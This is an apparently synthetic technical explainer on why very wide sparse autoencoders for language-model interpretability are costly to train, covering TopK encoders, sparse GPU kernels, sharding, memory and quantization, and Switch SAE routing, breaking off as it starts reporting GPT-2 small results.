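# Cheaper architectures for very wide sparse autoencoders

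## What is a very wide sparse autoencoder, and why would anyone need one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those numbers into parts that a person can interpret. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Each part is one entry in a learned list, or dictionary, and the length of the list is the SAE's width, M. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million on OpenAI's GPT-4. Both groups wanted even wider SAEs, but each added entry increases the compute needed for training.

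### Activations and superposition

The language model under study, called the subject model, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each point in the stack, it holds a vector of d numbers for each token, called the activation. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. Anthropic's 2024 dictionary decomposed the residual stream at the middle of the network, and OpenAI's 2024 dictionary decomposed it five-sixths of the way through.

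Reading the d numbers one at a time reveals little because each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts, as Anthropic explained in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, the May 2024 announcement of its results. The usual explanation for this rests on two hypotheses. The first is that a network represents a meaningful concept as a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call these directions features. The activation for a token is then roughly a sum of features, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. The second hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

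Superposition causes interference. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so once features outnumber dimensions, some of them must overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of the others. Interference stays tolerable because features are sparse, meaning that any one token involves few of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the smallest case, in which two features are stored in a single dimension. A linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but a readout that also sets negative values to zero recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer. High-dimensional spaces also keep overlaps small, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about one part in 64.

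### How the autoencoder works

An SAE tries to run superposition backwards. Given an activation x, it looks for the few features whose sum would produce it. In the version that Gao and colleagues adopted, known as TopK, two equations do the work:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation x and multiplies the result by W_enc, a matrix with M rows and d columns, to produce one score for each of the M features. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column of d numbers per feature. The rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of the columns for the k kept features, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂. Training the GPT-4 dictionary took 40 billion tokens.

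Anthropic's SAEs had the same two matrices but controlled sparsity less directly, by setting negative scores to zero and penalizing the size of the remaining ones (an L1 penalty). This left fewer than 300 features active on an average token. The penalty also weakens features that should be active, which is one reason Gao and colleagues fixed k instead.

As a toy example, let d = 4, M = 8, k = 2 and b = 0. The eight decoder columns are the directions in the table. Each encoder row is the matching column multiplied by two-thirds, which offsets some of the double counting caused by overlap between the directions. If the subject model combines feature 1 at strength 5 with feature 5 at strength 2, the activation is x = (6, 1, 1, 1).

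| Feature | Direction | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4.00 | yes |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.67 | no |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.67 | no |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.67 | no |
| 5 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 3.00 | yes |
| 6 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 1.67 | no |
| 7 | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 1.67 | no |
| 8 | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 1.67 | no |

The SAE picks the right two features and rebuilds x̂ = (5.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). The strengths are 4 and 3 instead of 5 and 2, because the two directions overlap and each reading contains part of the other. Interference can also make the SAE miss a feature entirely. If the subject model combines feature 1 at strength 3 with feature 2 at strength 2, then feature 2 scores only 1.33 while features 5 and 6 score 1.67 each, so TopK drops feature 2 even though it was present. The overlaps in this example are far larger than those in a real model, but the mechanism is the same.

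The toy example also shows where the computation goes, since the encoder scored eight features to use only two. The number of features scored for one token, called the candidates per token, equals M in an ordinary SAE. Anthropic's largest dictionary therefore computed about 34 million scores per token and kept only about one in 110,000.

Researchers, or a language model working for them, name a feature only after training, by looking at the texts on which it fires. One feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held that feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. They also found features for deception, sycophancy and security flaws in code. Features like these make a complete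 dictionary attractive, because someone checking a model for signs of deception could miss them if the dictionary lacks the relevant feature.

### Measures of quality

Reconstruction error is the mean squared error between activations and their reconstructions. Researchers usually divide it by the error from always predicting the mean activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the mean. Explained variance is one minus that ratio. In the toy case, the squared error is 1 and the squared length of x is 39, so if the mean activation is zero, the normalised error is 2.6% and the explained variance is 97.4%. Anthropic's three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, each explained at least 65% of the variance.

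Loss recovered asks how well the subject model still predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Write L for the model's prediction loss, where lower is better:

loss recovered = (L with zeros − L with x̂) / (L with zeros − L with x)

An SAE no better than setting the activations to zero scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any SAE scores well by comparison. The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%, a figure Gao and colleagues thought uninformative. They also reported that, with the rebuilt activations in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Some researchers use the mean activation as the baseline instead of zero, and Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the two baselines.

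Neither measure tests whether the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each one its own dictionary entry. We would learn nothing from those entries, so lower error does not by itself show that a wider dictionary is better.

An SAE can also have far fewer working features than its nominal width, because some features die, meaning they stop firing. Both 2024 teams counted a feature as dead if it hadn't activated over ten million tokens. About 2% of the features in Anthropic's smallest SAE were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left roughly 12 million live features out of 34 million. A 32-fold increase in width had therefore produced only an elevenfold increase in live features. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead when they took no precautions. They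 reduced this to 7% at 16 million features by initializing the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and adding a second objective that trains dead features to predict what the live ones miss. Their SAE therefore had about 15 million live features, more than Anthropic's largest, which was twice as wide.

A transcoder is closely related to an SAE. It has the same encoder, sparse middle and decoder, but it predicts the output of part of the network from that part's input instead of rebuilding the activation it receives. That part is usually the MLP, the block within each layer that processes every token separately. A transcoder therefore approximates a step of the computation, while an SAE describes a state between steps. Researchers want more features from both, and adding features to either takes more computing resources.

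### The case for width in 2024

The best-known evidence that 34 million features were too few is that Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest SAE, even though Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. To search for a concept's feature, the researchers fed the model a prompt naming the concept, took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token, had the model write an explanation of each, and asked a human rater whether any explanation singled out the concept.

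A more systematic test tied coverage to frequency. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 single-word names in each category, the team compared how often a name occurs in the training text with whether the dictionary had a feature for it. Common names nearly always had one and rare names often did not. In all three SAEs, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of its own feature lay slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest that means about one occurrence in 12 million tokens, or a little rarer. Templeton and colleagues extrapolated: a concept that turns up once in a billion tokens should need a dictionary with around a billion live features. (A feature that rare would fail the ten-million-token test for being alive, so a dictionary of that size would need a new definition of death.)

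"Scaling Monosemanticity" acknowledges a weakness in this argument. A concept without a dedicated feature may still be present in the rebuilt activation, because several features together can pick it out. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The borough test looks for one feature per borough, so it cannot detect such combinations. Some of the added features also drew finer distinctions between things already covered. A single San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature SAE corresponded to two in the 4-million-feature SAE and eleven in the 34-million-feature one. But the larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest, so not all of the added features were subdivisions of existing ones.

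Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that their list of features was "orders of magnitude short", and they had no estimate of the total. They wrote that getting all the features in all the layers would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models", which they called untenable. Anthropic's public announcement described a full set as "cost-prohibitive" with current techniques, since the computation would "vastly exceed the compute used to train the model in the first place". Neither document gives the ratio, and outsiders cannot work it out because Anthropic did not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

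A rough calculation supports the direction of the claim, though. Training compute is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. If an SAE must see each feature a fixed number of times to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, then data must grow in proportion to width, and compute grows as the square of width. A billion live features is about 80 times 12 million, which implies about 7,000 times the compute for an SAE at one place in one network. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth in data on GPT-4, roughly as width to the power 0.65. That would reduce the factor to about 1,500, but they add that this trend must eventually break down, because it would leave each feature with almost no data to learn from.

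The problem grows with the size of the subject model. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture, holding k at 32. The larger the subject model, the more features its SAE needed to reach a given reconstruction error, and the more slowly the error fell as they added features. This suggests that a dictionary wide enough for one generation of models would be too narrow for a larger successor. Both teams named a mixture of experts as a possible solution, in which each token uses only a small part of a very large dictionary.

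Work since 2024 has weakened the belief that wider is better. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), many of the features that a dictionary gains as it grows are more selective versions of existing ones. Shi and colleagues report that feature absorption also tends to get worse with width. In absorption, a general feature stops firing on cases that a more specific feature covers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE provides, so some kinds of analysis may not need a learned dictionary.

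## Where does the compute go, and how much do sparse kernels save?

The toy example scored eight features to use two. After scoring, a training step must also rebuild the activation, measure the error and work out how to adjust both matrices. In a plain implementation, the whole step takes six matrix multiplications of equal size. Gao and colleagues wrote programs for the GPU, the processor that runs this training, to skip inactive features. This removes almost all the computation in five of the six multiplications. The sixth, the encoder's forward pass, still scores every feature.

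### A running example

Suppose d = 8,192, M = 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) and k = 64. This M is close to the width of OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's d, but 8,192 is common for open models with around 70 billion parameters.

To score the features for one token, the encoder does one multiplication and one addition for each entry of its matrix, or 2Md floating-point operations (FLOPs). In this example, that is 2.7 × 10¹¹. A language model's forward pass takes about two FLOPs per parameter for each token, so scoring the features takes as many FLOPs as running a model with 137 billion parameters. If the subject model has 70 billion parameters, the encoder does about twice as much arithmetic as the entire subject model.

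The encoder and decoder together hold 2Md parameters, which is again 2.7 × 10¹¹. Each parameter takes about 16 bytes during training: four for the weight, four for its gradient, and eight for the two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimizer. The total is 4.4 TB, enough to fill 55 GPUs with 80 GB each before loading any data.

### The six computations of a training step

The gradient of the training loss (the squared error) with respect to x̂ is g = 2(x̂ − x). In the toy example from the previous section, x = (6, 1, 1, 1) and x̂ = (5.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), so g = (−1, 1, 1, 1). The first entry is negative, so raising the first number of x̂ would lower the loss. The six computations are as follows.

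1. **Encoder forward pass.** W_enc(x − b) and TopK produce the kept scores, which in the toy example are 4 for feature 1 and 3 for feature 5.
2. **Decoder forward pass.** W_dec z + b gives the reconstruction x̂.
3. **Latent gradient.** ("Latent" is another word for feature.) Multiplying the transposed decoder by g gives the effect on the loss of raising each feature's strength. The toy values are −1 for feature 1 and +1 for feature 5, so training pushes feature 1 up from 4 and feature 5 down from 3, towards the true strengths of 5 and 2.
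4. **Decoder gradient.** Each feature's column receives g multiplied by the feature's strength, which is (−4, 4, 4, 4) for feature 1. The six inactive features receive zero.
5. **Encoder gradient.** Each feature's row receives the activation, less the offset, multiplied by the feature's latent gradient. That is (−6, −1, −1, −1) for feature 1, and again zero for the six inactive features.
6. **Pre-bias gradient.** The learned offset b enters the encoder before any scoring, so a change in b changes all the scores. Finding its gradient means multiplying the latent gradients by the transposed encoder.

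Each of these involves a vector and a matrix with Md entries, so each takes 2Md FLOPs per token if the code doesn't skip zeros. The total is 12Md FLOPs per token, or 1.6 × 10¹² in the running example.

Most of that arithmetic has no effect, because only 64 of the more than 16 million features are active on any one token. An inactive feature adds nothing to the reconstruction. It also gets no gradient, because TopK sets its score to zero and would still do so if the score changed slightly.

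### The two kernels

A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU. Gao and colleagues used two main ones to exploit this sparsity.

DenseSparseMatmul multiplies an ordinary matrix by one that is nearly all zeros, using only the nonzero entries. In the decoder forward pass, the sparse matrix holds the feature strengths, with 64 nonzero entries per token. For each token, the kernel fetches, scales and adds 64 decoder columns instead of all 16.8 million. The same kernel computes the decoder gradient by multiplying the reconstruction gradients by the sparse strengths, and the encoder gradient by multiplying the activations by the sparse latent gradients.

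The latent gradient needs a different kernel because the decoder and g are both dense and only the output can be sparse. MatmulAtSparseIndices takes two dense matrices and a list of positions, and computes their product only at those positions. For each token, it computes 64 dot products, one for each kept feature.

Reordering the operations is enough to reduce the compute for the pre-bias gradient. All tokens in a batch (the tokens processed before each optimizer update) share the same offset b, so only the sum of their gradients matters. Gao and colleagues therefore sum the score gradients over the batch, then multiply the result by the encoder once instead of once per token. With B tokens in a batch, this reduces the compute per token by a factor of B.

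The table gives the result for the running example with B = 131,072.

| Computation | Dense cost per token | Method | Cost per token afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | none | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Decoder forward pass | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | DenseSparseMatmul | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
| Latent gradient | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | MatmulAtSparseIndices | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
| Decoder gradient | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | DenseSparseMatmul | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
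| Encoder gradient | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | DenseSparseMatmul | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
| Pre-bias gradient | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | sum over the batch first | 2.1 × 10⁶ |

The encoder forward pass stays dense because all 16.8 million scores must be computed to find the 64 largest. The other steps can be sparse once those 64 are known. Avoiding the full computation requires predicting where the largest scores will be, for example with a router.

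The speedup in arithmetic is therefore

12Md / (2Md + 8kd + 2Md/B) = 6 / (1 + 4k/M + 1/B),

which comes to 5.9999 in the running example. It is already 5.98 for a dictionary of 65,536 features with the same k and B, so making a dictionary wider brings almost no further gain. The kernels divide the cost by six, but what is left still grows in proportion to M.

With the same compute, a sixfold gain in efficiency allows a dictionary about 2.4 times wider if training data must grow in proportion to width, or about 3 times wider if data grows at the slower rate measured on GPT-4. But reaching a billion live features requires a dictionary about 80 times wider.

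The saving is still large in absolute terms. Training the running example on 40 billion tokens, as many as OpenAI used for its largest dictionary, would take 6.6 × 10²² FLOPs with dense code and 1.1 × 10²² with the kernels. That is about 46,000 GPU-hours against 7,600 on GPUs that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, roughly 40% of an Nvidia H100's peak.

The sixfold figure is a count of operations. Gao and colleagues write that a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scales, which is more than the reduction in operations can explain. The rest presumably comes from moving less data. They stored the decoder transposed, so that the d numbers for each feature are adjacent in memory and the GPU can read them together, and they fused many smaller operations to avoid writing out intermediate results. Their remedy for dead features, an extra objective, adds only about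 10% to the computation because decoding is fast and the objective reuses scores that the encoder has already computed.

### Splitting one dictionary across 512 GPUs

A dictionary this size does not fit on one GPU. Gao and colleagues split the matrices of their 16-million-feature SAE into 512 pieces (512-way sharding). In the running example, each piece would cover 32,768 features and take 8.6 GB, including its optimizer state.

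Sharding complicates TopK because the 64 largest scores overall could be on any of the GPUs. Each GPU can rank its own 32,768 scores, but the GPUs then have to exchange candidates to find the overall top 64. They do this with an all-gather, in which every GPU receives what all the others send. One shard could hold all 64 of a token's top scores, so to guarantee the right result, each shard has to send its own top 64, which makes 32,768 candidates per token across all shards.

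Gao and colleagues limited the exchange to a "capacity factor" of 2 per shard, which usually means that a shard may send at most twice the number of winners it would hold if they were spread evenly. That would be about 128 candidates per token across all 512 shards, 256 times fewer than in the safe version. A shard with more winners than its limit loses the excess. The team thought the exchange could be reduced further, but only with changes to NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs.

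An SAE is also awkward to parallelize. A language model has dozens of layers, so engineers can place different layers on different GPUs, or fetch the next layer's weights while the current one is running. An SAE has only two layers, so Gao and colleagues found that neither technique applied, and they had little computation to overlap with communication.

Their main remedy was to use a very large batch, 131,072 tokens in most experiments, compared with the 2,048 or 4,096 typical of earlier SAE work. Some of the overhead of coordinating GPUs occurs once per step regardless of the number of tokens, so a larger batch reduces the overhead per token.

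On GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, SAEs trained to convergence reached the same loss at different batch sizes once the team adjusted the other training settings. But batch size mattered substantially for runs that stopped earlier to get the best loss for a given amount of compute. The 16-million-feature SAE also stopped before convergence, for lack of compute, so its large batch may have made its loss worse.

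### What public kernels have achieved

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance Seed report the best recent measurement on many GPUs. They trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a dictionary whose features read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones, on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Each token used 360 features, an average of ten per layer.

The initial version splits both the encoder and the decoder by feature, so each GPU holds some of the features. Each GPU can compute only its own features' contribution to the output, so the GPUs have to add up full-length partial results for every token. The improved version splits the encoder by feature but the decoder by output dimension. Each GPU holds a slice of every decoder column, receives the list of selected features and their strengths, and computes its own slice of the output independently.

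In the running example, this would replace an exchange of 8,192 numbers per token (16 KB at two bytes each) with 64 feature indices and strengths (about 0.4 KB). Zhuo and colleagues timed four versions on 128 GPUs with 8,192 tokens per batch, counting memory reads and writes as part of compute time.

| Version | Step | Compute | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder both split by feature | 1.025 s | 0.800 s | 0.224 s |
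| Decoder split by dimension, zeros still multiplied | 0.552 s | 0.451 s | 0.101 s |
| Active decoder entries copied out, then added up | 0.436 s | 0.334 s | 0.102 s |
| Copying, scaling and adding fused into one kernel | 0.355 s | 0.281 s | 0.074 s |

The fastest version is 2.9 times faster than the starting point. About 70% of the time saved came from the version in the second row, which still multiplies by all the zeros. Moving less data therefore helped more than skipping arithmetic. Based on operation counts alone, a much larger speedup was possible, because a 36-layer CLT has 666 decoder matrices and only 36 encoder matrices.

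The fused kernel is simpler to use with TopK, which fixes the number of active features, so programmers know the size of every array before the step begins. JumpReLU, a popular alternative, activates a feature whenever its score exceeds a learned threshold, so the number of active features varies from token to token. Software for training JumpReLU CLTs has to monitor that number and switch from dense to sparse decoding once it falls low enough.

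In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) sped up OpenAI's published kernels by computing the reconstruction error inside the decoder kernel. On a single GPU, with 65,536 features, d = 2,304 and k = 128, the time per training step fell 5%, from 10.48 to 9.92 milliseconds, and peak memory stayed the same. Their employer, T-Tech, has released the code as *Flex SAE Kernels*.

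A small gain is expected, since the baseline kernels had already removed most of the decoder's arithmetic. But the benchmark used a batch of only 64 tokens, for which the encoder forward pass takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs. An H100 should finish that in well under a millisecond, so most of the 10 milliseconds must have gone to something else, probably reading and writing the parameters. The 5% gain may therefore not carry over to a large batch.

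### Memory

The feature scores also take a lot of memory. TopK needs all of a token's scores at once, and the simplest code stores them for the whole batch. In the running example, that is 131,072 × 16.8 million scores, or 4.4 TB at two bytes each, which happens to equal the memory used by the parameters and their optimizer state. Gao and colleagues also found that the scores took up much of their memory.

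This limit appears at small scale too. EleutherAI trained transcoders on a 135-million-parameter model using one Nvidia A40 GPU. For an ordinary transcoder 128 times as wide as its input, EleutherAI had to cut the batch from 32 text sequences to 16.

The memory for scores is easier to reduce than the memory for parameters, because a program can process the batch in pieces and add up the gradients. With pieces of 4,096 tokens, the scores in the running example would take 137 GB instead of 4.4 TB. EleutherAI's public training library, sparsify, has an option for this. Its documentation, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, gives a command that trains SAEs on every second layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using at most 48 GB on each of eight GPUs.

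A program can also process the features in blocks. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, combined this with lower numerical precision to train 1,048,576 features on one H100. The subject model, Gemma-2-2b, has d = 2,304, so the SAE had 4.8 billion parameters. At 16 bytes each, these would fill 72 of the GPU's 79 usable gibibytes (GiB), and training at full precision did not fit.

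The block method recomputes the widest intermediate results, 65,536 features at a time, instead of storing them. It leaves the training objective unchanged. In two direct comparisons, it cut memory use to 51% of the baseline and made each step 1.3 to 1.4 times slower.

Lower precision saved memory and time. At 262,144 features, storing the weights in 16 bits and Adam's running averages in 8 bits cut memory from 49.6 to 22.5 GiB and the time per step from 0.179 to 0.127 seconds. With both methods together, the million-feature SAE used 56.5 GiB, including the subject model, and took 0.78 seconds per 4,096-token step. That run lasted only 200 steps, to show that the SAE could be trained, and the quality tests stopped at 524,288 features.

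A standard test of SAE quality is to train simple classifiers on a few SAE features and check how well they recognize known concepts. On this test, chanind-goodfire found that lower precision made no difference larger than the variation between repeated runs. But reconstruction error was 23 times that of full precision on tokens at the start of a sequence, where Gemma's activations are about 14 times larger than usual.

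Stochastic rounding removed most of the damage. It rounds each number up or down at random, so small updates are preserved on average. The error fell to 2.1 times that of full precision, and each step took about 1.6% longer. The training data deliberately excluded those tokens, and Zhuo and colleagues discard tokens with extremely large activations from both training and evaluation, so some users would never encounter the problem.

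The failure was harder to avoid in SAEs with learned thresholds. Rounding in the 8-bit averages erased most of the updates to the thresholds, and the SAE settled at 70 active features per token, compared with 17 in the full-precision run. The problem did not show up in the training loss. Keeping only the thresholds in full precision largely fixed it, though this was tested in only one short run.

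If the same recipe worked at the scale of the running example, each parameter would need about 6 bytes instead of 16: two for the weight, two for the gradient and one for each of the two running averages. The parameters would then take 1.6 TB instead of 4.4 TB. No one has tested the recipe at that width. Gao and colleagues also kept a running average of the weights in memory, which would add 1.1 TB at four bytes per parameter.

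### Costs that a cheaper encoder leaves in place

Adam updates every parameter at every step, including those of features that did not fire. In the running example, each batch contains 131,072 × 64 activations, or 8.4 million, so at least half of the 16.8 million features do not fire in a batch. The update requires little arithmetic, but the optimizer has to read 16 bytes for each parameter and write 12 back, for a total of 7.7 TB of memory traffic per step.

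The update takes about 5 milliseconds when spread over 512 GPUs that each move 3 TB per second. Scoring the features for a batch of 131,072 tokens takes about 180 milliseconds on the same GPUs, so the update adds little to the total. With a batch of 4,096 tokens, scoring would take only 5.5 milliseconds, and the update would account for nearly half of the total. If a router cut the encoder's work by a factor of 64, the update would take longer than scoring even at the larger batch size.

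Collecting the activations also takes compute, because it requires running the subject model. This takes two FLOPs per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses on that token (mixture-of-experts models use only some of theirs). For a dense model with 70 billion parameters, that is 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token. This is about 8% of the total when the SAE training step is fully dense, and about a third when it uses sparse kernels.

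The real figure can be lower if a team reads activations from the middle of the network, because it can stop the model there and save half the compute. It can be higher because neighbouring tokens in a text have related activations, so researchers like to mix tokens from many texts in each batch. Zhuo and colleagues keep at most 512 randomly chosen tokens from each sequence and shuffle the kept tokens in a buffer that holds 163,840. If a sequence has 4,096 tokens, the subject model processes eight tokens for every one used to train the dictionary.

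A team can instead save the activations to disk and reuse them. In the running example, one token's activations take 16 KB at two bytes per number, so 40 billion tokens would fill 655 TB for a single layer. The sparsify library avoids this by computing activations during training without storing them. The drawback, according to its documentation, is that every new run on the same model and data has to recompute the activations. This can be a problem when a team needs many runs to find good settings.

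Collecting activations also limits how much a better encoder can reduce training compute. With sparse kernels, the running example uses about 4.1 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, of which 1.4 × 10¹¹ go to running a 70-billion-parameter subject model. An encoder that needed no compute would therefore reduce the total only by a factor of about three. For a mixture-of-experts subject model with 20 billion active parameters, the limit would be about eight. Training several SAEs at once raises this limit, because one pass through the subject model yields activations at every layer. With SAEs on ten layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, each would account for a tenth of the collection compute, and an encoder that needed no compute would reduce the total by a factor of about 20.

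## Can a router replace the search over all features?

With sparse kernels in place, almost all the remaining arithmetic in a training step goes into scoring every feature to find the few largest scores. A router, which is a small network, can avoid most of this work by sending each activation to one part of the dictionary, called an expert, so that only that expert's features are scored. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2025) introduced this design as the Switch SAE. In its experiments, the Switch SAE often matched an ordinary SAE's reconstruction error with about a tenth of the compute. At equal width it did worse, partly because different experts learn duplicate features. Another group later found no advantage even at equal compute.

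### One token's path through a Switch SAE

The name comes from a language model design that Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer described in *Switch Transformers* (2021). They replaced some of the model's feed-forward layers with sets of parallel experts and sent each token to one expert per set. Earlier designs had used at least two because researchers thought a router could not learn without comparing experts, but Fedus and colleagues found that one was enough.

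A Switch SAE with N experts divides its M features into N groups of M/N. Each group has its own encoder and decoder, and the router adds a matrix W_r with one row per expert:

p(x) = softmax(W_r(x − b_r))

x̂ = p_i(x) · W_dec,i TopK(W_enc,i(x − b)) + b, where i is the expert with the largest p

To show the steps, we can split the toy dictionary from the first section into two experts, with features 1 to 4 in expert A and features 5 to 8 in expert B. We keep k = 2 and all offsets at zero. The activation is again x = (6, 1, 1, 1), which the subject model built from feature 1 at strength 5 and feature 5 at strength 2.

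1. The router multiplies x by W_r and gets one score per expert. Suppose the scores are 2.2 for A and 0 for B.
2. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. The token goes to expert A.
3. Expert A scores its four features at 4.00, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.67. TopK keeps feature 1 and one of the three tied features, say feature 2. Expert B computes nothing.
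4. Expert A's decoder produces (4, 0.67, 0, 0). Multiplying by the router's probability of 0.90 gives x̂ = (3.6, 0.6, 0, 0).

The last multiplication shrinks the reconstruction, but it lets training adjust W_r. A tiny change in W_r almost never changes which expert has the largest probability, so the choice alone provides no gradient. Multiplying the output by the probability makes the loss depend smoothly on W_r. In the toy case, a larger probability for A would lengthen x̂ and bring it closer to x, so training raises A's score and lowers B's. The experts can learn to produce larger outputs to compensate for the shrinkage.

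This gradient shows whether more of A's output would have helped on this token, but not what B would have produced, because B never ran.

Routers also tend to collapse onto a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training, which makes it a better choice for the next batch. The usual remedy, which Mudide and colleagues took from Fedus and colleagues, is to add a load-balancing term to the loss:

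L_aux = N · Σ f_i P_i

Here f_i is the fraction of the batch that went to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gave to expert i over the batch. With perfect balance, every f_i and P_i is 1/N and the sum is 1. If the router sends everything to one expert with certainty, the sum is N. Because f_i is computed by counting tokens, it has no gradient and acts as a weight on P_i. The more tokens an expert has just received, the harder training pushes its probability down.

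The full training loss is the reconstruction error plus α · L_aux, where α sets the strength of the balancing. For language models, Fedus and colleagues tried values from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵ and settled on 10⁻². In the Switch SAE, the balancing term also improved reconstruction.

Balanced routing also matters for the hardware. Fedus and colleagues capped the number of tokens each expert could process per batch, and tokens over the cap skipped the layer. This works in a Transformer because the residual connection passes a skipped token's activation to the next layer, but an SAE has no such bypass, so a skipped token would have no reconstruction.

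### The cheapest number of experts

The router scores N experts and the chosen expert scores M/N features. Each score takes 2d FLOPs, so the cost of encoding one token is

C(N) = 2d(N + M/N).

Increasing the number of experts, N, reduces the compute needed to search each expert but increases the compute needed for the router. The derivative of the total with respect to N is 2d(1 − M/N²), so the total is lowest at N = √M. There, the router and the selected expert use equal compute, and the total is 4d√M, compared with 2dM for the dense encoder.

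In the running example, with d = 8,192 and M = 2²⁴, encoding takes the least compute with 4,096 experts of 4,096 features each. It then takes 1.3 × 10⁸ FLOPs per token, about 2,000 times fewer than the dense encoder's 2.7 × 10¹¹. The table adds the compute for running a 70-billion-parameter subject model, first for a single SAE and then for ten SAEs on ten layers that share one pass through it.

| Experts | Features per expert | Encoder FLOPs per token | With subject model, one layer | With subject model, ten layers (per SAE) |
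|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (dense) | 16.8 million | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 4.1 × 10¹¹ | 2.9 × 10¹¹ |
| 8 | 2.1 million | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 128 | 131,072 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 65,536 | 256 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |

The largest Switch SAE that Mudide and colleagues tested in their 2025 experiments had 128 experts, while the theoretical optimum is 4,096, or 32 times as many. The difference hardly affects total compute. With ten layers, 128 experts already reduce the compute per SAE by a factor of 18, and 4,096 experts would raise that factor only to 20.

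The formula also leaves out the router's backward pass. Each softmax probability depends on all N scores, so every row of W_r receives a gradient on every token, which adds 2dN FLOPs. Including the backward pass moves the optimum to about 2,900 experts and 1.9 × 10⁸ FLOPs.

Routing also reduces the memory for a batch's scores, from 4.4 TB to 34 GB with 128 experts or 2.1 GB with 4,096. But storing and updating the parameters takes as much memory as before.

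With a router, encoding compute grows only with the square root of the number of features, so memory becomes the limit for very wide dictionaries. For about a billion features (2³⁰), the optimum is 32,768 experts, and encoding takes 1.1 × 10⁹ FLOPs per token, less than 1% of what it takes to run the subject model. But the dictionary would have 1.8 × 10¹³ parameters. At 16 bytes each, including optimizer state, they would fill 281 TB, the memory of about 3,500 GPUs with 80 GB each.

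### Results on GPT-2 small

Mudide and colleagues trained their main SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where d = 768. Each run lasted 100,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 820 million tokens of web text. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison had 24,576 features, or 32 per activation dimension. Besides TopK SAEs, they tested ReLU SAEs (the older kind, with an L1 penalty) and Gated SAEs, which compute whether a feature is active separately from how strongly.

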